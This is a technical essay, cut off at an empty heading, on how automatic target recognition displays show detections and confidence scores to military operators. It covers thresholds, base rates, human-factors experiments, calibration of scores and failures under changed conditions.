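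Radars also have thresholds, since a very weak echo never becomes a track. But once the Vincennes had a track, its consoles could show it as "unknown" if nobody could identify it. A display that draws only the detections above a threshold has no equivalent of "unknown". Above the threshold, detections that scored 0.51 and 0.99 get identical boxes unless the designers distinguish them. Identical boxes repeat the air-defense error of showing a category without its uncertainty.

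One remedy is to let operators lower the threshold, perhaps only over an area that already interests them. They would then see the netted launcher, along with more false boxes. The number of additional false boxes depends heavily on how rare launchers are.

### Why most boxes can be wrong

A region might contain 100,000 objects that a detector could box, such as trucks, sheds, cranes and farm machinery, and only 100 of them might be launchers. If the detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everything else, it draws 90 true boxes and 999 false ones (1 percent of 99,900), so only about 8 percent of the boxes are right.

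Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that get a box. Here, precision is 8 percent and recall is 90 percent.

Raising the threshold removes false boxes, but it also removes some boxes around real launchers. The table continues the example with two higher thresholds. At the middle threshold, the detector finds 70 percent of launchers and flags 0.1 percent of other objects. At the high threshold, it finds 50 percent of launchers and flags 0.01 percent of other objects.

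| Display threshold | Launchers with a box | Launchers without a box | False boxes | Boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

These figures are invented, but a single detector could produce roughly these results. Its sensitivity, *d′*, is about 3.6 or 3.7 in every row, and only its criterion changes. The high threshold makes the display look far more trustworthy, but the model is no better at telling launchers from cranes, and the display now omits half the launchers.

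A common way to choose a threshold is to maximize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.15 at the low threshold, 0.52 at the middle one and 0.63 at the high one, so an engineer who chose by F1 would pick the high threshold and leave 50 launchers unmarked. F1 counts an unmarked launcher and a false box as equally bad, but few commanders would, and they might disagree about which is worse.

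The low threshold could still be very useful to an analyst looking for leads, even though 92 percent of its boxes are wrong. At ten seconds each, the analyst could check all 1,089 boxes in about three hours, while checking all 100,000 objects would take about 278 hours. The same display would be dangerous for a gunner who had two seconds to decide and took each box for a target.

The same detector would also look much better on a practice range. If 100 of the 200 objects there were launchers, the low threshold would give 90 true boxes and about one false one, so 99 percent of boxes would be right. Accepting every box would be sensible there, but soldiers who kept that habit in the countryside would accept many false ones.

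### What boxes do to a search

Boxes often help people find things. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers look for human figures in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without an aid that highlighted some of the figures. The soldiers detected more figures with the aid, especially at night. They were also better at telling friend from enemy when a figure was highlighted. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes the researchers' simulator, in which a soldier stands among screens and looks down a modified rifle while yellow boxes appear in the sight around some of the figures.

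The Air Force radar experiment was less encouraging. Twelve volunteers looked for the Scud launcher in 180 images, both with four boxes on each and without boxes. A truck of similar shape and a communications van were always parked nearby. The volunteers found the launcher 79 percent of the time with or without boxes, and took about as long, but the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. See and colleagues consider the extra confidence a benefit, since operators need to trust their own decisions. That seems generous, given that the volunteers were no more accurate.

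Accuracy with the boxes varied widely between images. When boxes covered all three vehicles, the volunteers found the launcher 88 percent of the time. When all four boxes were on background, they found it 71 percent of the time, and correct answers took 8.3 seconds instead of 5.5. See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose boxes are all false is worse than no aid. That comparison is shaky because the 71 percent comes from 60 images on which the detector had failed, while the unaided average of 79 percent comes from all 180. Those 60 images may have been harder for people too.

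Even an accurate box can do harm by drawing attention away from objects without one, an effect psychologists call attentional tunneling. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens (2001) as evidence that conspicuous cues draw attention away from unexpected targets. In a targeting display, the unexpected object could be a school bus beside a boxed launcher, or a weapon missing from the model's training images.

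Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, describe a similar result from their earlier work. Participants played a tank gunner who also had to operate a ground robot and answer questions over a radio. A reliable aid signaled the direction of each enemy through a vibrating belt and a display. With the aid, the gunners hit more enemies and did better at their other tasks, but they noticed significantly fewer of the civilians, whom the aid did not signal. Chen and Terrence think the aid let gunners switch back to the robot sooner, which left them less time to look around. This mechanism differs slightly from tunneling, since the gunners may have been looking at another screen altogether, but the danger to a civilian without a box is the same.

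Gardony's team tested whether a softer mark would cause less tunneling. They had 41 soldiers guard a checkpoint in virtual reality and analyzed data from 40. As a figure in camouflage walked towards them, the soldiers had to judge from its pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each soldier did this with a yellow box around the figure, with a soft yellow glow around it, and with no mark. The aid also wrongly marked three or four of the about ten civilians usually in view.

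The marks made hardly any difference. Soldiers were no quicker to look at the approaching figure and no better at identifying it, and they reported about 87 percent of the window civilians overall. With the box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 meters instead of nearly 28. The glow frustrated them more than having no mark did, possibly because it flickered.

Boxes may still cause tunneling despite this result. The figure could start from only four places, so nobody needed a box to find it. The window civilians also had only four possible positions, moved slightly to attract attention, and appeared in about 80 percent of trials. The researchers acknowledge that this may have turned an unexpected event into a routine second task. Tunneling mostly makes people miss things they aren't looking for, and these participants had been told to look.

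### False boxes, missing boxes and misplaced boxes

A threshold trades false boxes against missing ones, so it would help designers to know which do more harm. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested this for the US Army's night-vision laboratory with 140 students and online workers. The participants clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland while an aid put small tank icons above some objects. The aid's only errors were icons above houses for one group and tanks without icons for the other. Its accuracy ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

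False icons reduced accuracy far more than missing icons did. People whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people whose aid missed some, even though every tank in their scenes had an icon. They were also twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. They spent less time on each scene as false icons increased, while the other group searched longer when their aid missed more tanks. An aid that missed tanks never made people less accurate than having no aid.

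The design may exaggerate the difference. At each level of reliability, both groups saw 36 objects that were marked or should have been. For the false-alarm group, the errors were marks on houses, so at 25 percent reliability that group had 9 real tanks to find, while the other group had 36. People tend to miss rare targets more often, which may explain some of the extra misses.

The participants also had no time limit and searched every scene, regardless of what the aid marked, so missing icons did little harm. The finding probably doesn't carry over to analysts who open only the images that contain boxes.

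In a 2008 experiment, Chen and Terrence found that whether misses or false alarms did more harm depended on the person. Twenty-four students did the gunner's job with an aid that was "60 percent reliable". For half of them, it signaled all ten enemies and gave eight false alarms. For the rest, it signaled two of the ten enemies and gave no false alarms. Students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better with the aid that missed enemies, perhaps because they kept looking for themselves. Students who rated themselves poor at it did better with the aid that gave false alarms. These results are only suggestive, because each group had just 12 people and was split again by a questionnaire. But the experiment shows that the word "reliable" can mislead, since both aids had the same reliability figure even though one had a recall of 100 percent and the other 20 percent.

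Some earlier experiments tested how many false boxes people can tolerate. In work by Jauer and colleagues (1986), which See and colleagues review, operators picked the right target in radar images 67 percent of the time without an aid. They did no better with an aid that produced three false alarms per image, but reached 90 percent when it produced one and 93 percent when it produced none. Fulkerson (1980) found that more than four false alarms distracted people, but that having very few made them uneasy. These limits are per image, so a threshold that meets them over a desert may produce far too many false alarms over a town.

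Boxes can also be in the wrong place. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, paid online workers to count sea creatures in aquarium pictures, with about 36 people in each condition. De Witte (2023), in the master's thesis behind the paper, reports these averages:

| Marks on the picture | Counting error | Seconds per picture | Trust (out of 100) |
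|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | not applicable |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 64 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 63 |
| Twice as many boxes, half of them false | 2.5 | 21.9 | 29 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 24 |
| Accurate dots at the center | 0.7 | 15.8 | 58 |

Shifting the boxes slowed people down but did not make their counts less accurate or lower their trust. Extra and missing boxes reduced both accuracy and trust, although people still counted better with these flawed boxes than with no boxes. De Witte and colleagues conclude that engineers who build detectors for human users should care more about F1 than about exact box placement.

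That is reasonable for counting fish, where a box works even if it only touches the fish, but in targeting somebody may take coordinates from the box. A 12-meter box can sit 4 meters off its vehicle and still have an IoU of 0.5, which many benchmarks accept as a correct detection. Those 4 meters could matter a great deal if the launcher is parked against a house.

Counting error was half as large with dots as with accurate boxes, probably because crowded boxes overlap and form new rectangles that look like extra detections. This suggests dots might be better for a crowded vehicle park, though a dot doesn't show how much of the picture the model classified as one object.

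### Whether operators read a box as an identity

Some boxes mark a location without identifying what is there. The radar system that See and colleagues tested had no working classifier, so a box meant roughly "bright region here". The researchers suggest that volunteers still took a box as confirmation, reasoning that the launcher must be at a spot both they and the system had picked. The higher confidence ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

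An unlabeled box can also carry information about identity. Reiner and colleagues varied whether their aid was more likely to detect enemies, more likely to detect friends, or equally likely to detect both. The highlighting was meant only to show where a figure was. But the soldiers' criterion for identifying highlighted figures shifted with the aid's bias, so they treated the highlighting as a hint about who the figure was. Their criterion shifted less than an ideal observer's would have, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta".

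Treating a box as a hint that a figure is an enemy can be rational. Suppose an aid boxes 90 percent of enemies and 45 percent of friends. If enemies and friends are equally common, a boxed figure has a 67 percent chance of being an enemy. If there are nine friends for every enemy, the chance is only 18 percent. A soldier who moved from the first setting to the second with the same aid, and kept reading a box as "probably an enemy", would be wrong roughly four times out of five.

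The virtual-reality experiments give less reason to worry. In the 2022 experiment, soldiers leaned towards calling the approaching figure an enemy, but a box made no clear difference to their errors. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a follow-up in which every approaching figure had a box, sometimes with a threat estimate above it. Soldiers called only 34 percent of the clearest figures enemies, although half of them were. That share should have been higher if soldiers took a box to mean "enemy". But in both experiments friends and enemies were equally likely to have a box, so a box gave soldiers no information about which one they were seeing.

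Experienced analysts also adjust how readily they accept objects as targets according to how reliable they think the boxes are. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues gave 12 Israeli Air Force analysts radar images of targets and decoys. Red rectangles surrounded some of the objects, and the researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles marked real targets. Each set of images had a matching set without rectangles.

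| Rectangles on real targets | Targets marked: with / without rectangles | Decoys marked: with / without rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% / 58% | 27% / 18% |
| 50% | 69% / 69% | 23% / 24% |
| 33% | 52% / 66% | 21% / 26% |

The analysts marked more targets and more non-targets when the rectangles were good than when they were poor. Their sensitivity did not change significantly at any level of rectangle accuracy, so the rectangles mainly changed their criterion, meaning how readily they marked something as a target. When 33 percent of the rectangles were right, the analysts found fewer targets than without help. In the launcher example above, 8 percent of the boxes were right, far below any level these analysts faced.

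Telling operators how often an aid is wrong seems to make their decisions more consistent. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton had people look for underwater mines with an aid whose false-alarm rate varied. The number of false alarms changed how willing they were to report a mine if they did not know the rate. When they knew it, they trusted the aid more and their willingness stayed steadier.

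Such advice is harder to give when soldiers can adjust the threshold, because every change alters the false-alarm rate. Some sensors under development in 2018 were meant to let soldiers adjust the detector's sensitivity, and Monfort and colleagues recommended limiting these adjustments. Missing an enemy usually seems worse to a soldier than checking a false alarm, so soldiers may turn the sensitivity up until false marks crowd the view and they start missing real targets. Participants in the study might not have noticed this problem, since those with the false-alarm-prone aid trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs.

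## Whether a confidence score means what it says

A display threshold works as long as real launchers tend to score higher than cranes, whatever the exact scores are. Printing the score beside the box is riskier, because most people will read 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that the label is right. Sometimes that is correct, but in other cases the true figure is 70 or 25 percent, and the screen looks the same.

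### Where the number comes from

For each object, a classifier calculates one raw number per category, called a logit, which can be of any size. A function called softmax then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With *z* for a logit, the score for category *k* is:

score of *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all categories

Suppose the logits for an object are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "crane" and 1 for "truck". Softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the display shows "launcher 0.84". Some detectors also calculate an objectness score, which rates whether the rectangle contains any object, and multiply the softmax score by it. With an objectness of 0.9, the launcher's score would be 0.76. Other detectors treat "background" as one more category.

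Softmax makes any three numbers add up to 1, so a total of 1 doesn't show that the scores are real probabilities. It also divides the whole score among the categories the model knows. If those are launcher, crane and truck, a combine harvester's score is split among the three, possibly unevenly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes the common practice of rejecting low-scoring objects as unknown, which assumes that unfamiliar objects score low.

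Training tends to push scores up as well. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explained how in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). During training, a model's penalty keeps shrinking as its score for the correct category rises. Even after the model labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty by moving its scores from 0.90 to 0.99, although it will not be right that much more often on new images. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent, but the penalty on those images rose because the network's probability estimates got worse.

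Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks were more overconfident, but this has not held up as a general rule. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later work in which some of the newest designs were among the best calibrated. A model's size or age is therefore not enough to judge whether its scores are reliable, and someone has to measure its calibration.

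### Measuring the gap

Score calibration is how closely a model's scores match how often it is right at each score. To check it, engineers run the model on images whose contents they know, sort the detections into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. If a bin holds 200 detections with an average score of about 0.9 and 140 of them are correct, the share is 0.70 and the gap is about 0.20.

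Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections:

ECE = sum over bins of (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |share right − average score|

The table puts that bin in an invented test of 1,000 detections.

| Average score | Detections | Real | Share right | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
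| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.07, which sounds fairly good, but the gap is 0.20 for the boxes that an operator is most likely to accept.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. In the earlier launcher example, 8 percent of the boxes at the low threshold were right. A detector that gave each of those boxes a score of 0.08 would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help an analyst decide which to open first.

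Calibration, like precision, depends on how common the targets are. Suppose a detector is tested on a practice range where half the objects are launchers, and nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 are real. In the countryside of the earlier example, with 999 other objects for every launcher, the same detector would produce 999 false detections at that score for every nine true ones. Less than 1 percent of the detections scored at 0.9 would then be real.

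### Why detectors are harder to calibrate

A classifier scores every image in a test, but a detector scores only what it finds. Lane points out that missed objects have no score, so they don't affect calibration. A detector that boxed 10 of 100 launchers, scored each box 0.9 and was right about nine of them would be perfectly calibrated. It is also hard to measure how often a detector correctly finds nothing, because nobody can count the non-objects in an empty field.

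An operator may still assume that an area without boxes is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether two detectors' scores could be used to estimate the probability that a region is empty. For regions of one size, the calibration error was 0.99, close to the worst possible. A correction with two adjustable numbers cut it to 0.002, but for regions of other sizes, the same correction left the error about as large as with no correction.

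ECE can be misleading for detectors, which often produce many boxes with scores near zero. If the test above had included another 9,000 such boxes, nearly all of them false, the ECE would have dropped to about 0.007, but the boxes scored 0.9 would still have been right only 70 percent of the time.

Engineers must also decide what counts as a correct box. The usual rule, an IoU of at least 0.5, penalizes small position errors more heavily when the object is small. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone images, where a person fills about 0.09 percent of the picture. Shifting a box by two pixels sideways and one up leaves an IoU of 0.87 if the box is 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 if it is 4 by 12. Leaving aside detections near another person, 84 percent of those that failed the IoU test were close enough to count as correct under a measure based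 on distance instead of overlap.

The choice affected the scores too. When Zhang and Su added a standard calibration step to training, with IoU deciding which boxes were right, calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images where people stood out least. The step had trained the detector to give low scores to boxes that were visibly on a person. The changes are small, and Zhang and Su chose the distance measure themselves, although a separate check on how far the boxes were off-center supported it. On a display, a score of 0.9 could mean "a person is here" or "a person is here and the box fits", and an operator who takes coordinates from the box needs to know which.

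The error in a score can also vary with an object's position in the picture and its size. Lane cites work showing that detectors are generally worse calibrated near the edges. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) found that scores from detectors that search for whatever a user types were too low by an average of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. A display that applied one threshold to all objects would drop the small ones first.

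### Temperature scaling

The best-known repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the model and then leave it alone.
2. They run it on labelled images that were not in its training data and record the logits.
3. They divide all the logits by a single number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. They try different values of *T* and keep the one that gives the lowest penalty on those images.
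4. In use, the software divides every new logit by the same *T*.

With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the scores become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The object is still labeled "launcher", but its score drops from 0.84 to 0.63.

Finding *T* takes a fraction of a second. For one network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, using it cut the ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent. More elaborate methods seldom did much better on images. Simple corrections also seem to work for detectors. Zhang and Su cite a comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression, which maps old scores to new ones with a flexible curve that never falls, clearly beat a detector with calibration built into its training.

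Temperature scaling can't find a missed object or correct a wrong label, though. A crane labelled "launcher" keeps that label and only gets a different score. Because one *T* applies to everything, temperature scaling also can't fix a model whose scores are too high for trucks and too low for launchers. Engineers can correct groups separately. In the open-vocabulary detectors, a correction by object size cut the ECE for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047, but it also moved more false detections up the ranking.

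Changing the scores can also change which boxes appear. If the display threshold was 0.7, the launcher that went from 0.84 to 0.63 would disappear unless someone also lowered the threshold. Calibration also doesn't determine where the threshold should be. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that better-calibrated scores don't by themselves guarantee any particular miss rate.

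The most serious limit for military use is that the method needs labelled images from the same conditions in which the model will work, which Guo and colleagues state as an assumption. Nobody has such images at the start of a war, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, calls recalibration without them difficult.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift can leave scores high while accuracy falls. This happened in an experimental Air Force program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. Engineers had trained it on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then gave it images from another sensor that showed several missiles from nearly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it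 was right 90 percent of the time". These were round figures in a talk, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once. Still, the case is worse than the "F-14" tag on the Vincennes, because a confidence score suggests that somebody has measured the uncertainty, and the tag had no score.

Reports about snow are more common but less informative. The Kyiv Independent, relaying Bloomberg's figures, reported that Maven recognized tanks correctly 30 percent of the time in snow, about half its usual rate. In Latent AI's *Four Standards for Edge AI Survivability* (2026), a former Pentagon official who supported Project Maven described a dataset suited to "desert clear-sky, high-sun conditions" and a drop in performance on snowy ground. Neither account gives the models' confidence scores. If those scores fell as far as accuracy did, an operator who could see them would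 have had adequate warning that the detections were less reliable.

Researchers outside the military have compared models' confidence scores with their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study by Ovadia and colleagues in which several popular methods for estimating a model's uncertainty became much less well calibrated when the data differed from the training data. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that earlier models that label each pixel of a satellite image were consistently overconfident in cloudy areas. The paper's own model stayed close to calibrated there, so overconfidence isn't inevitable.

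A network's accuracy on data unlike its training data is also hard to predict from ordinary tests. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who work mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of military target (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). The networks differed only in their random starting values. On real radar images taken from similar angles, their accuracy ranged from 70 to 87 percent. On real images from a higher angle, it ranged from 11 to 96 percent. The second set had only 114 images of two kinds of target, so the extremes may be partly due to chance, but nobody could have picked the networks that did well on it from the first test alone.

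*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) reports that a network trained only on simulated radar images recognized 43 percent of real targets. Adding a small number of real images (up to 250) to the training data raised this to 86 percent.

Shift can also make a detector miss objects, which no confidence score reveals. The trade magazine R&D World reported on a detector whose precision fell from 94 to 80 percent on images from outside its original dataset, while its recall fell from 85 to 14 percent. With 100 real objects in view, the operator would have gone from seeing about 90 boxes to about 18, most of them still right, and might well have concluded that the area held few objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from two studies of road scenes, in which shift hurt detectors mainly by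 causing misses, and recalibration could repair the scores while accuracy still fell.

### Warnings about unfamiliar images

Software can try to recognize when an image is unlike anything in the training data (out-of-distribution detection). One method uses the list of numbers that a network calculates just before its final scores. The software measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest list for a training image, and issues a warning if the distance exceeds a limit. Engineers set the limit so that only about 1 percent of familiar images trigger the warning.

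Rainey and colleagues tested this on four of their networks, which they had trained on simulated images with heavy noise added. The ranges below cover all four networks.

| Test images | Images with a warning | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
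| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | not applicable |

The warnings flagged every absurd input, but they did not reliably indicate whether a label was right. Removing the noise triggered many warnings about images that the networks labelled almost perfectly. At the higher angle, the network with the most warnings was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such warnings can't replace a measure of performance. At an Army workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Ankur Taly of Google made the related point that large changes in a model's inputs do not necessarily change how well it performs.

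The warnings may still have some use as a prompt to look again. On real images from similar angles, the weakest network correctly labeled 76 percent of the images without a warning and 52 percent of those with one. But 223 of its 417 wrong labels came without a warning, and an operator who checked only the labels with warnings would have accepted all 223.

Flynn and colleagues worked on a narrower problem, recognizing vehicle types that were missing from the training data. They trained networks to respond weakly to some non-target vehicles, hoping the networks would also respond weakly to vehicles they had never seen. A combination of 25 networks, trained partly on real images, responded more weakly to the unknown vehicle in about 95 percent of random pairs of one known and one unknown vehicle. The same combination labelled 92 percent of known targets correctly. When a fixed cutoff for rejecting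 unknown vehicles was added, overall accuracy fell to 74 percent, largely because many unknown vehicles still got a known target's label.

A warning that works would give these displays something like the "unknown" symbol on an air-defense console, but it might tell the operator little more than that the object is unfamiliar. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026), a paper on recognizing drones by radar, notes that one family of earlier methods put every unfamiliar object into a single reject category. With such a method, a display would give the same warning for a new type of launcher and a combine harvester.

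### What a display needs before it shows a number

To justify showing a score of 0.9 beside a launcher, designers need to know how often detections with that score were right on similar images, and how many detections were checked. If 70 percent of 200 detections were right, the true rate is probably between 63 and 76 percent, but if only 20 were checked, the same result means it could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. The test also has to match the sensor, angle and season in which the display will be used, and roughly the share of objects that are launchers. It has to judge whether a box is correct by the same rule the operator has in mind.

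A calibration result holds only for the version of the model that engineers tested. When companies retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, any earlier calibration would have needed rechecking.

Operational records could supply some of the missing tests, but they are a skewed sample. Damage assessments cover only objects that somebody chose to strike, so they leave out detections that analysts rejected and launchers that the model missed. Analysts' labels cover more cases, but if analysts mistake cranes for launchers, calibrating the model against their labels will build the same error into its confidence scores.

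The display would also have to store the test conditions and compare them with the image on the screen. If nobody has tested the model in snow, there is no sound basis for printing 0.9 beside a launcher in snow, and "untested in snow" would be more accurate.

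## How confidence is shown and what operators do with it

Once engineers have tested a detector well enough to trust its scores, they still have to decide how to show the scores to operators. The table gives the main options for an object that a model has labeled "launcher" with a score of 0.72.

| Format | What appears on the screen | What the operator can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| No score | A box labeled "launcher" | Whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99 |
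| Number | "launcher 0.72" | How many test images the number rests on |
| Band | "launcher, medium" | Where in the band the score falls |
| Color or line style | A yellow or dashed box | What yellow means, without training |
| Bar or dots | Seven filled dots out of ten | Small differences between scores |
| Graded alarm | "Warning" instead of "Danger" | How often a "Warning" is real |
| Words | "This is probably a launcher" | What number, if any, "probably" stands for |

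A band or a color is quicker to read than a number, but it exaggerates some differences and hides others. If "high" begins at 0.70, detections scored 0.69 and 0.71 look different although their scores are nearly equal, while 0.71 and 0.99 look the same. Colors may also have other meanings. An operator who associates red with danger could take a red box for a dangerous object when the designer used red to show high confidence in the label.

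### What operators ask for

In 1997, operators aboard the E-8C JSTARS, a US Air Force radar aircraft that watches vehicles on the ground, tried out software that looked for mobile missile launchers. It drew colored boxes on the radar image, with labels such as "TEL UP" for a launcher with its missile raised. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues collected the views of four operators in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (1998). All four gave confidence levels the top mark for importance, and three asked for a confidence rating on the display. One wanted something simple, "like 60, 70, 80%". The software already listed each object's probability in a separate window, but two of the three operators who rated the window's effect on workload said it added some. The operators probably wanted the number on the radar image, where they were already looking.

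The operators also wanted to be able to hide the software's markings, and Riegler and colleagues recommended an on/off switch. They advised using the same colors on every workstation, with different box shapes as a backup. The suggestions are sensible, but the trial didn't measure whether a confidence rating helped anyone find a launcher.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing target-recognition probabilities on a tactical map, permanent labels and dots that revealed the probability when the user hovered over them. Users understood the situation better with the labels, which kept all the relevant probabilities visible. The sample was small, and a real map with hundreds of labels might be unreadable.

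### Scores on radar images

*Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, a University of Haifa study, had 12 expert radar-image analysts use three formats in which software marked possible targets. One format used a different shape for each of three confidence levels (below 0.70, about 0.80 and over 0.90), another used a number for each level, and the third used the same ellipse regardless of confidence. The analysts found about as many targets with each format, and their sensitivity hardly differed. They made slightly fewer false alarms with the plain ellipses, though the difference was only borderline significant.

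The analysts did pay attention to the ratings. They accepted fewer real targets and fewer false ones as the confidence level fell, so the ratings affected how readily they accepted a detection without helping them tell targets from other objects. The study argues that ratings would still improve performance in real life. They might, and an experiment with 12 people could easily miss a modest benefit, but this one didn't show any.

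Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, ran a larger experiment with 115 students and analyzed data from 106. The students looked for enemy vehicles and soldiers in simulated radar images, which appeared for one second each. For 80 of the students, most images came with a message that a target could be present and a confidence score of 25, 50 or 75 percent, shown as a number on a colored bar. The scores were perfectly calibrated, so three-quarters of the images scored at 75 percent contained a target.

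The students answered "target" for 36, 54 and 75 percent of the images at the three scores. Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and it is a poor way to use a score, even though it looks like good trust calibration. At a score of 75, someone who could make out nothing in the images would be right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) if they said "target" for a random 75 percent of them, but 75 percent of the time if they always said "target".

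False alarms also rose with the score, from 36 percent at the lowest score to 63 percent at the highest. Sensitivity was no better with the aid, at 0.29 compared with 0.31 for students who worked without it. That comparison may understate the aid's benefit, because the 0.29 seems to be an average of the students' sensitivity at each score. Students can't use the score to tell targets from other images that have the same score. The score is useful for deciding when to say "target" more readily, and an average of this kind leaves out that benefit.

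A score of 25 percent was as useful as one of 75, since it meant that three in four images with that score had no target. But many students said they relied on the aid only at 75 percent, because they thought it was wrong at 25 and 50. Spain suggests that the display could have shown 75 percent confidence that no target was present, instead of 25 percent that one was. A box reading "launcher 0.25" could confuse operators in the same way, because the label names the less likely possibility.

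The aid's reputation also affected how students responded. Half of the 80 students read that a top military research firm had built it, and the other half read that it came from a small technical college and fell short of military standards. Both groups used the same aid, but those who read that the research firm had built it said "target" more often (58 percent versus 52) and made more false alarms (51 percent versus 45).

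### When the target is hard to see

The "expert" label influenced students more when the images were noisy. Students who saw that label then answered "target" for 82 percent of the images scored at 75 percent and 64 percent of the images scored at 50 percent.

Gardony and colleagues found a related effect in their follow-up experiment with soldiers. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards each participant. In two of the three conditions, the figure's box had a threat estimate above it, on a scale from certainly friendly to certainly enemy. One condition showed the estimate as a bar that filled up, and the other showed it as a row of ten dots. The researchers expected the dots to work best because people often understand "7 out of 10" better than a percentage.

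Neither version clearly affected the soldiers' errors overall, but there was an effect for figures whose camouflage was purely friendly or purely enemy. With only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. For figures that started 75 meters away, about 18 percent of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38 percent of their "friend" answers. With the dots, 33 percent of "enemy" answers were wrong. The bar seems to have had a similar effect, although its printed figure of 39 percent lies outside its own margin of error and may be a misprint. For figures that started at 50 meters, the soldiers stayed cautious in all three conditions.

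Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust such estimates more when they can't see well. But the simulated estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it most when it was least accurate. The finding comes from one subset of the figures and 29 soldiers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### One figure for the whole aid

A display can also give the aid's overall error rate without scoring each object. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 students looked for mines in sonar images with an aid that had two settings. The stricter setting found 39 of 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms on 50 images without mines, while the looser one found 45 mines and raised 12 false alarms. Both settings were right 83 percent of the time, so operators could not have told them apart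 from overall accuracy alone.

People who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more, and their willingness to report mines varied less. But knowing the rate didn't improve their sensitivity, and at the looser setting the students did slightly worse than in their second session without the aid.

Before the mine experiment, Neyedli had studied a combat-identification aid that displayed its reliability, working with Hollands and Jamieson. In such aids, a device on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet. As with IFF, a missing reply is ambiguous. The most useful figure for the soldier is therefore how often a missing reply means an enemy, which changes with the number of friendly soldiers nearby.

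### Graded alarms

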